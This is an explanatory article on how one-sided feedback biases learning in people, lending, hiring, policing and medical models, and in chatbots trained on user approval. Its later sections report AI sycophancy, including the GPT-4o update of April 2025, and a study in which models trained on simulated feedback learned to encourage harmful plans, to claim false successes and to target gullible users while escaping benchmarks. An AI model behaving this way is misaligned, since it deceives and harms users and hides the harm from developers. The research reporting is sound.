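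Learning rates may also change during a task. In *Learning From Success or Failure?* (Harada, 2020), 113 students made 100 choices from four decks of cards, two of which paid more each time but lost money on average. The bias towards good news remained after a correction for repetition, but it disappeared when the model allowed learning rates to rise and fall with the size of recent surprises. Neither model fit every student best. In the model with constant rates, students with a stronger bias towards good news earned less, whereas in the model with changing rates, those who learned faster from good news tended to earn more.

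Some evidence still supports the asymmetry. When Sugawara and Katahira applied their combined model to two older datasets, the asymmetry remained in one of them. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) cites an experiment by Chambon and colleagues (2020) in which people showed the bias after choosing freely but not when they had to follow a computer's choice. This fits the idea that people protect their own decisions, but it could also be that people form habits only from choices that were their own.

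*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, reports that fitted learning rates generally show the same asymmetry across different contexts and species. This makes a fluke in one laboratory unlikely. It does less to rule out the possibility that the fitting method itself creates the asymmetry, since the same method could also create it in monkeys.

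The dispute is mostly about the cause. People in the experiments clung to an early favourite, but a habit of repeating choices or low starting expectations would also make them do this. The cause matters for correcting the behaviour, because giving failures more weight would do little for someone who is simply repeating earlier choices.

### What carries over to programs

The settling formula holds for anything that follows the two-rate rule, including students and programs. The explanation for mistaken dislikes also applies more widely. One-sided feedback misleads a lender in the same way, for example.

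The fitted learning rates don't carry over to other tasks or other kinds of agent. They depend on the task as well as the person. In the experiment with full feedback, Palminteri and colleagues found lower average rates for the pairs that switched than for the 75/25 pairs, in the same people. The rates also depend on what else the model includes, as the dispute shows. Some of the proposed causes are also specific to people. Palminteri and colleagues speculate that ignoring evidence of a mistake helps to maintain self-esteem, which gives no reason to expect the same bias in lending software.

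A program's developers don't have to guess its learning rates, because they set them or can look up how they change, and they can rerun the training with different ones. Many programs don't have separate rates for good and bad news. The policy-gradient methods used on language models adjust the probabilities of answers directly, so it would be meaningless to say that a chatbot learns at 0.36 from good news and 0.22 from bad.

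### When a moderate asymmetry helps

A biased estimate can still lead to better decisions, because a learner can pick the right option without knowing its exact value. Under a softmax rule, choices are partly random, but the learner picks the better option more reliably when the gap between the estimates is wide, and unequal learning rates can widen that gap.

Bergerot and colleagues simulated agents choosing between two options in three environments. Results counted as +1 or −1. The unbiased agents had a rate of 0.1 for everything, and the biased ones had 0.15 for confirming results and 0.05 for contradicting ones. The settling formula gives a rough idea of what to expect from an agent on its own, with the same degree of randomness as in the simulations:

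| Environment | Success rates of the two options | Picks the better option, equal rates | Picks the better option, 3:1 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% and 10% | 83% | 92% |
| Mixed | 60% and 40% | 83% | 77% |
| Rich | 90% and 70% | 83% | 67% |

The simulations broadly agreed. A lone biased agent earned more than an unbiased one in the poor environment, had no clear advantage in the mixed one and earned less in the rich one. Giving successes extra weight widens the gap between the estimated values of the better and worse options when successes are rare, but pushes both estimates towards the maximum when successes are common.

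Even in the poor environment, only a moderate asymmetry widens the gap. The formula gives the widest gap when α+ is about 4.6 times α−. At a ratio of 100, the gap is less than a third as wide as with equal rates.

A designer could get some of the same benefit by making an unbiased agent's choices less random. But people can't adjust their own randomness so easily, so a mild bias may be useful to them. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the bias could have evolved because natural environments resemble the poor environment.

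When agents could also see what others chose and earned, biased agents did better as the group grew, while unbiased agents gained almost nothing. In the rich environment, agents with a 3:1 bias matched those with equal learning rates in groups of about two, and agents with a 9:1 bias did so in groups of four to six. A lone agent with a 9:1 bias comes to value options that succeed 90% and 70% of the time at 0.99 and 0.95, so if it starts with the worse option, it has little reason to switch. Bergerot and colleagues found that strongly biased agents in the rich environment split into a high-earning and a low-earning pattern, and that small groups became polarised.

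## Records from lending, hiring, policing and medicine

A student who refuses a good bean in a computer game loses a few points, but when a bank or a hospital wrongly turns someone away, that person bears much of the harm. Records of real decisions can help show how large such mistakes are, but they lack the outcomes that would have followed if the people turned away had been accepted, so researchers have to estimate those outcomes from other evidence.

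| Decision | Outcome on record | Missing outcome | What researchers use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing an applicant | Whether interviewees got the job | Whether rejected applicants would have got it | Similar interviewees; random assignment to strict or lenient recruiters |
| Granting a loan | Repayment by borrowers | Repayment by refused applicants | Loans granted at random |
| Sending a patrol | Crime that officers find | Crime where nobody patrolled | A survey of drug use |
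| Testing for a heart attack | Results of tested patients | Disease in untested patients | Heart attacks and deaths in the next 30 days |
| Choosing a dose for sepsis | Survival after that dose | Survival after other doses | Patients whose doctors chose the other doses |

### Hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without interviewing them, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The study measured an applicant's quality as the applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed.

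It compares the recruiters with two algorithms. Both start from the same statistical model, fitted to people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and both select as many applicants as the recruiters did from January 2018 to April 2019. One picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, so it relies on past successes. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

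Uncertainty is high for applicants whose education, experience or demographic details are rare in the data. An applicant with a 15% chance and an uncertainty of 0.08 scores 0.31, higher than the 0.24 for an applicant with a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.02. After every 100 applicants, both algorithms add the new outcomes to their data and refit.

| | Recruiters | Past successes | With uncertainty bonus |
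|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Their share of the past-success algorithm's selections was about a third of that. Their share of the bonus algorithm's selections was nearly double their share of applicants, but estimated quality was about five percentage points lower. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the bonus algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, still above their share of recruiters' selections, and estimated quality fell slightly.

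The quality estimates are less certain than the demographic ones, because most people the algorithms selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated these applicants' quality by inverse-propensity weighting, which works only if recruiters didn't act on relevant information missing from the data. That assumption is plausible because the recruiters saw little beyond a standard online form.

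The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The people chosen by strict recruiters were not hired more often, which suggests that those recruiters weren't detecting hidden weaknesses. Li and colleagues then looked at applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Among these applicants, 8.5% of those with a high score from the bonus algorithm were hired, against 6.3% of those with a low score. For the past-success algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps favour the algorithms, but each has a standard error of nearly three points, so they only weakly support the large gains in the table. Even if those gains are real, a company with a fixed number of vacancies would need fewer interviews to fill them rather than triple its hires.

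Because the two algorithms started from the same records, the difference between 4.2% and 24.3% comes from the exploration bonus, not from past discrimination. But the records already reflected the recruiters' choices. Black people made up 9% of applicants in the later period and 5% of interviewees. The study also measures quality by managers' hiring decisions, so if managers discriminated, both algorithms would learn to predict that discrimination, and exploration couldn't correct it.

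Neither algorithm improved noticeably over the 16 months, so the real outcomes don't show that exploration corrects an algorithm's wrong estimates. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the records so that Black applicants' quality rose steadily until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The bonus algorithm soon selected almost only Black applicants. The past-success algorithm eventually caught up, but it took much longer because it rarely selected applicants whose outcomes would have revealed the change.

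The company never used either algorithm. In the replay, the algorithms could learn only about people they selected whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The bonus algorithm would learn more from its exploration if it were actually used.

### Lending

Few lenders make loans to a random sample of applicants, and fewer share the results. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sample from a provider of very small loans to check its methods against the whole population of applicants.

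One study reports that testing a credit-scoring model only on accepted borrowers makes it look more accurate than it is and misleads researchers who compare methods for correcting the model. The study tested two remedies. The first, called *reject inference*, guesses whether some refused applicants would have repaid and adds them to the training data. It improved the models only modestly. Trying to remove all the bias made predictions worse, because the noise from the guesses outweighed the benefit of the correction.

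The second remedy changes how the lender evaluates the model, but not the model itself. The lender starts with prior estimates of how likely refused applicants are to default and uses them to draw many random sets of outcomes. It measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together for each set, then averages the results. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would earn about 8% more profit.

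Suppose a lender accepts 60% of applicants, 5% of whom default, and that 25% of those it rejects would have defaulted. Judging by its own borrowers, the lender would expect 5% of applicants to default if it accepted everyone, but 13% would. Missing outcomes can therefore make a lender too generous when it expands, as well as too strict with groups it has wrongly excluded. The 8% effect on profit is an average and doesn't show how many creditworthy people the lender had been refusing.

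Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited an American online lender whose software approves and prices loans without human intervention. Their main data cover monthly repayments on 79,251 loans from 2019. If the lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%.

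The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt them from the same input variables. The rebuilt model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Relative to their actual risk, women paid too much and Black borrowers too little. A model that also used race and gender removed these errors. It would have raised the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and lowered the rate for Black applicants by 3 points. American law forbids lenders to use such a model.

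Both errors can be explained without one-sided feedback. They are visible in the repayments of people who got loans, so the lender had the information. Its model couldn't use it, because groups with the same financial details repaid at different rates and group membership was not a permitted input. Even so, the error about women could also lead to mistaken refusals.

Coots and colleagues point out that their audit compares returns only on loans that were made, so it would detect no discrimination if a lender turned away minority applicants at random and then offered fair prices to the rest. They also had to infer race and gender from names and other indirect information, so they may have understated the gaps between groups.

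### Policing

Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur, and have sent patrols there. Officers record more of the crime in places they patrol, and the software uses those records to make its next predictions. Unlike a lender, the department gets some information about places it patrols less, because residents report crimes. But residents seldom report some offences, such as drug use, so records of these depend heavily on where officers patrol.

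Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a predictive policing company, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use that those records missed, they combined a national health survey with city population data. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few mostly non-white and poorer areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols to those areas, targeting Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

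This first result did not depend on feedback, because the algorithm was only reproducing the existing pattern of enforcement. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As the additional crimes entered the data, the algorithm assigned increasingly high probabilities to crime being concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

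The survey covers drug use but not where people buy, sell or use drugs, so it is an imperfect measure of where drug crime happens. PredPol also said its product didn't predict drug offences. The simulation shows what the algorithm would do with those records, not what it did in Oakland.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent neighbourhood A and blue balls neighbourhood B:

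1. Each day the department draws a ball at random, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back.
2. If officers find a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%. If the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 blue ones because of past enforcement, A's share stays at 75% on average, so the feedback preserves the old imbalance but doesn't, on average, enlarge it.

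If A has even slightly more crime than B, almost every patrol eventually goes there. Suppose officers find crime twice as often in A as in B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. Ignoring chance, when the number of red balls has grown 81-fold, to 810, the number of blue balls has grown only by the square root of that, ninefold, to 90. A then gets 90% of patrols with 67% of the crime. The shift can be slow when the crime rates are close. If A's rate is only 10% higher, the department records about 30,000 crimes before A gets even twice as many patrols as B.

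The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose changes the second step. When officers find a crime, the department draws another ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls have different colours. If A gets 90% of patrols, a crime found there has a 10% chance of counting, while a crime found in B has a 90% chance. The expected additions are

A: 0.9 × crime rate in A × 0.1

B: 0.1 × crime rate in B × 0.9

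The patrol shares cancel out, so the new balls reflect the crime rates, and the urn settles at two red balls for each blue one. This uses the same principle as inverse-propensity weighting, except that the department discards some of the common observations instead of giving extra weight to the rare ones.

Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's algorithm on the Oakland records and found the same runaway pattern, which their correction prevented. A department could apply the correction by filtering the data it feeds into the software, without changing the software. Reports from residents weakened the feedback but didn't remove it. The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both places. If officers stop and search more people in A, their records will overstate A's crime rate even after filtering.

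Both studies are simulations on real records. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where some patrols followed an algorithm's predictions and others followed human analysts' predictions. The racial mix of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The trial is better evidence than the simulations about a system in use, although Mohler and Brantingham had helped to found PredPol. However, it compared the algorithm with existing police practice, so both could have been equally biased.

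### Heart attacks in untested patients

In emergency departments, doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery, and hospitals learn the results only for those they test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model to predict test results and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. For untested patients, they used later health records to see who had a heart attack or died soon afterwards.

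Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk and who gained little from the test. They also failed to test many high-risk patients, who then had heart attacks or died at high rates. Doctors might have had good reasons not to test some patients, such as those too frail for treatment, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared hospital shifts in which staff tested more or fewer patients for reasons unrelated to the patients. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better.

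Untested patients therefore include many who are ill. A developer who trains a model on hospital records has to decide how to handle their data, and the two simplest choices both cause problems.

One way to handle untested patients is to record them as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) analyses the harm this does when doctors test one group less than another. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men but only 40% of the women, regardless of who is ill. The records then show the disease in 16% of men and 8% of women, and a model trained on them will estimate women's risk to be half of men's.

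So far, the model has only copied the doctors' bias. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to test, it will test even fewer women, and the next records will show even less disease among them. Chang and Wiens warn of this effect for heart disease, which doctors have historically tested women for less often.

Their remedy keeps the results of tested patients and replaces each untested patient's "healthy" label with the model's current estimate of the risk. It then refits the model, adjusting for how likely each patient was to be tested, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. They report that this reduced the gap in performance between groups without lowering the model's overall accuracy. The evidence comes from artificial data and from real intensive-care records with simulated testing decisions. The method assumes that group membership has no effect on the disease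 once the model accounts for a patient's other characteristics, and it can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

The other choice is to leave untested patients out. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that this can produce a model that ranks untested patients in the wrong order. They trained models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from an American emergency department. The models learned to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass operation, learning only from patients whose arteries doctors had examined by catheter.

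Schubert and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on patients examined by catheter. On untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days, so the patients they ranked as higher risk tended to be safer.

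This happens because doctors also use information that an ECG doesn't contain. Suppose 10% of patients have a form of heart disease that causes severe chest pain but never appears on an ECG. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 80% of those with this disease and 5% of the others. Among patients with abnormal ECGs, another 30% have a disease that the ECG does show, and doctors test 90% of the group whether or not they have either disease.

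| | Ill among tested patients | Ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 64% | 2% |
| Abnormal ECG | 40% | 40% |

A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG indicates higher risk, a pattern that is badly wrong for anyone outside that group. More data from tested patients would only make the model more confident in this pattern, because it does hold for them.

The usual statistical correction, weighting patients by their estimated chance of being tested, also fails here when that estimate uses the ECG alone. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, it left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights that included the doctors' additional information raised the AUROC to 0.638. A model trained to predict only the disease that appears on an ECG ranked patients equally well.

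Models trained on Chinese patients showed a similar pattern. A model that predicted heart attacks caused by a complete blockage, which usually affect the ECG, scored 0.709 on untested American patients. One that predicted unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of angina scores had serious heart problems or died, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth.

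Selective testing probably doesn't explain all of this reversal. The angina model also scored below chance, at 0.402, for predicting the same events in American patients whom doctors had examined by catheter. Many of the Chinese patients without angina were having a heart attack, so the model may have learned to give heart attacks a low score. For the three American models, both the patients and the outcome differ between the two tests, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from each. No hospital used these models to decide whom to test, so the study shows the effect of doctors' past choices and not of feedback from a model's own choices.

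### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the doses.

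The AI Clinician agent learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions. Komorowski and colleagues described each four-hour period of a patient's stay by one of 750 patient states and one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The agent received a reward of +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. It therefore learned from deaths as well as survivals, unlike in success-only reinforcement, but the records didn't show what would have happened under treatments the doctors didn't give.

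Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the agent's policy would do better than the doctors had. In a separate set of about 79,000 admissions, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the agent's recommendations. But patients who are easy to treat may be more likely both to get the recommended doses and to survive. Doctors give high doses of vasopressors to the sickest patients, so if the records omit some signs of severity that doctors noticed, high doses will look more harmful than they are.

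*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, raises this problem and a second one about sample size. To estimate how a new policy would perform, researchers rely mostly on patients whose doctors happened to follow it. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, one every four hours. If each decision has a 70% chance of matching the policy, all 18 will match for only about 0.16% of patients, or 28 out of 17,000. The estimate then depends mostly on whether those few dozen people survived. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the agent's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it made clinical sense.

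In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of records for an easier goal, finding treatments to avoid. This requires evidence only about treatments that often preceded a death, whereas finding the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would turn out, including those that doctors rarely tried. They define a *dead end* as a condition from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next, and they look for treatments likely to lead to one.

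Fatemi and colleagues train two networks separately. The first receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the second receives +1 when a patient survives and 0 otherwise. The first network's value for a treatment indicates the risk of death even if all later treatment is as good as possible. They prove that if a treatment leads to a dead end with some probability, a safe policy should choose it with a probability of at most one minus that number. The policy should therefore choose a treatment with a value of −0.7 no more than 30% of the time. The second network serves as a check, since a patient near a dead end should also have a low chance of survival.

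In intensive-care records of sepsis, the networks flagged non-survivors much more often than survivors, in some cases many hours before death. Some of these patients had received treatments that the method would have advised against. This shows that deaths contain information about which treatments to avoid, but whether avoiding them would have saved anyone remains unknown, because the agent was applied only to old records. If doctors give a drug mainly to people who are already dying, and the records don't fully show how ill those people are, the method will wrongly identify the drug as a cause of death.

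## Chatbots and recommendation feeds that learn from users' approval

Chatbots and recommendation feeds learn from the people who use them, treating signs of approval as success. A feed counts clicks, shares and viewing time, and a chatbot's developer can count the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give its replies. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

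These signals are incomplete. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, and 20 users press thumbs-up and five press thumbs-down. A developer who trains on the ratings learns from only 25 replies, not the other 975. If one of the 20 satisfied users follows bad advice and regrets it a month later, the thumbs-up stays in the data. A feed can treat a lack of clicks on a post as weak evidence that the post failed, but it gets no reaction to a post it never showed, which is another case of one-sided feedback.

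If a recommendation feed's owner wants only viewing time and the feed gets as much of it as possible, the feed has no bias in the sense used here. But OpenAI discourages flattery in its specification for model behaviour, so a flattering ChatGPT falls short of the company's goal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to agree with and please users, even when criticism would serve them better, is usually called *sycophancy*.

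By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals that measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

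Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5, while users' approval scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If a quarter of the approval score is added to the main score, the frank reply totals 0.875 and the flattering reply 0.725. If the full approval score is added, the flattering reply leads with 1.4 to the frank reply's 1.1. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

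Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small number of users (an A/B test). Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company relied on the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

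The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, training on their approval makes a chatbot flatter them more, and the chatbot then scores higher on a test based on their approval.

It is less clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May is more cautious. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*,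 a news summary, reports that the company attributed the problem to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, a firmer claim than any in the longer account.

The rollback can't show what effect the thumbs-up signal had, because it reversed every change at once. To isolate that effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the signal, keeping everything else the same. Neither account reports such a comparison. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

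### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already run a controlled version of this experiment, with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, whose reactions come from another language model.
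2. The simulator rates the model's replies.
3. The researchers label the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down.
4. They train the model to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely.

They did this in four situations where a harmful reply could earn approval:

| Situation | Why a harmful reply earns approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
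| Therapy-like talk | The user wants support for drug use, theft or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who makes the harmful choice enjoys it at first and rates later replies higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

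The original model behaved well, apart from some of its advice on risky choices and a tendency to agree about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

This differs from success-only reinforcement because the training also penalised replies that got a thumbs-down. In preliminary tests, a variant of expert iteration, which imitates the best-rated replies, gave similar results. The problem came from what the simulated users approved of, so more negative ratings from the same users wouldn't have fixed it.

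It would be unrealistic for every user in the therapy conversations to reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them "gameable", with background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The rest were independent-minded and rated harmful replies badly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

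An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a good reply pleases 40% of gameable users and 80% of other users, while a harmful reply pleases 90% of gameable users and 10% of other users. If the model gives everyone good replies, its average approval is 79.2%. If it gives everyone harmful replies, the average is 11.6%. If it gives harmful replies to the gameable 2% and good replies to the rest, the average is 80.2%. Targeting therefore raises approval by one percentage point, and a developer who looked at the average would see a slight improvement.

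Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. They tried versions of this filter that used a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the rejected conversations as negative examples, but none was clearly best.

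In the therapy and political conversations, the vetoes removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming false successes, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. This behaviour is harder for the veto model to detect, because asking whether someone really wants to fly to New York in bad weather can look like ordinary advice.

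Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect these changes. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but only slightly reduced the harm in therapy conversations. General benchmarks rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which only the developer can do.

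The experiment isolates the effect of the reward well because the same model was trained with known simulated users. It doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, because the researchers built the susceptibility into the simulator. They also call the advice scenario unrealistic. Training on longer conversations of up to ten turns produced no extra harm, apparently because the training was unstable.

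They suggest that paid raters are somewhat safer than users, since the model usually has no information about the rater and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that raters share.

### Flattery measured in 2026

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured flattery in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and then had people use it. They compared the default model with versions whose system prompts told them to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly. In one test, the user states an opinion about language research before asking for the model's view. In another, a simulated user repeatedly pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

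| Version | Agrees with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strong flattery | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The default model yielded quite often, although nobody had told it to flatter. A user's phrasing also matters. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models flattered more in response to statements than to questions, especially first-person statements.

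In Naveed and Fain's first user study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. In the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the default.

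A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore move the model away from the accuracy-first version, but would have little reason to make it more flattering than it already was. The ratings don't prove that people disliked accuracy itself, because the prompts also changed the tone, and a model told to disagree may just have seemed brusque.

Which version of the chatbot people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who used the default. With about 50 people per version, a comparison based on one measurement per person would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

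Other experiments did find effects on users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises work in which flattering models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. In personal conflicts, flattered users became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering models more, so training on their approval would have rewarded the flattery that misled them.

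*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the longer-term effect described in its title. It mainly compares a flattering model with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. The neutral model is a better control than one that argues with the user, because the difference can't come from people's dislike of being contradicted.

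### How a feed can change its users' tastes

Flattery can change a user's opinion of themselves, and a feed may change what its users like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model this with one user and 100 items, such as video channels:

1. The user has an interest score for each item. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, a score of 1 means 73% and a score of −1 means 27%.
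2. The system shows the user five items.
3. For each of the five, a click changes the user's interest by δ, and no click changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.
4. The system updates its estimates and chooses the next five items.

The average change in interest each time an item appears is

δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

With δ = 0.01, an item with a score of 1 gains about 0.0046 per showing. Ignoring random variation, its chance of a click rises from 73% to about 99% after 500 showings. The chance for an item that starts at −1 falls from 27% to below 1%. The system's predictions therefore seem to keep improving, but part of the improvement comes from the user changing to fit them.

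Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing items over 5,000 steps. Random choice changed the user's interests slowly. Under the other four, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. A system given the user's exact interests produced extremes faster than standard bandit algorithms that had to learn them, so more accurate prediction makes this problem worse. Adding a little random noise to the system with exact information sped up the narrowing, because it helped the system find items with a larger δ, but adding more noise slowed the narrowing.

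They write that the user's interest in every item goes to an extreme, but their rule implies this only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as with a song someone has heard too often, and a high score drifts back towards 0. About half the items in the simulation have a negative δ. A system that shows whatever the user likes most will tend to drop these items as the user tires of them, leaving the ones that the user likes more with each click.

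The proposed remedy is to keep exploring and adding new items. When the stock of items grew from 100 to 600 over 10,000 steps, users' interests stopped becoming extreme under random choice and nearly stopped under UCB, an algorithm that always tries new items first. Thompson sampling, which explores new items less, needed the stock to grow to about 50,000. The two systems that chose without exploring produced extreme interests at every growth rate.

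The model assumes that clicking something can increase a person's interest in it, so it can't show that real users respond this way. It also leaves out links between items and the influence of other users.

### Engagement compared with what users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's feed with 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

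| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or their party's | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
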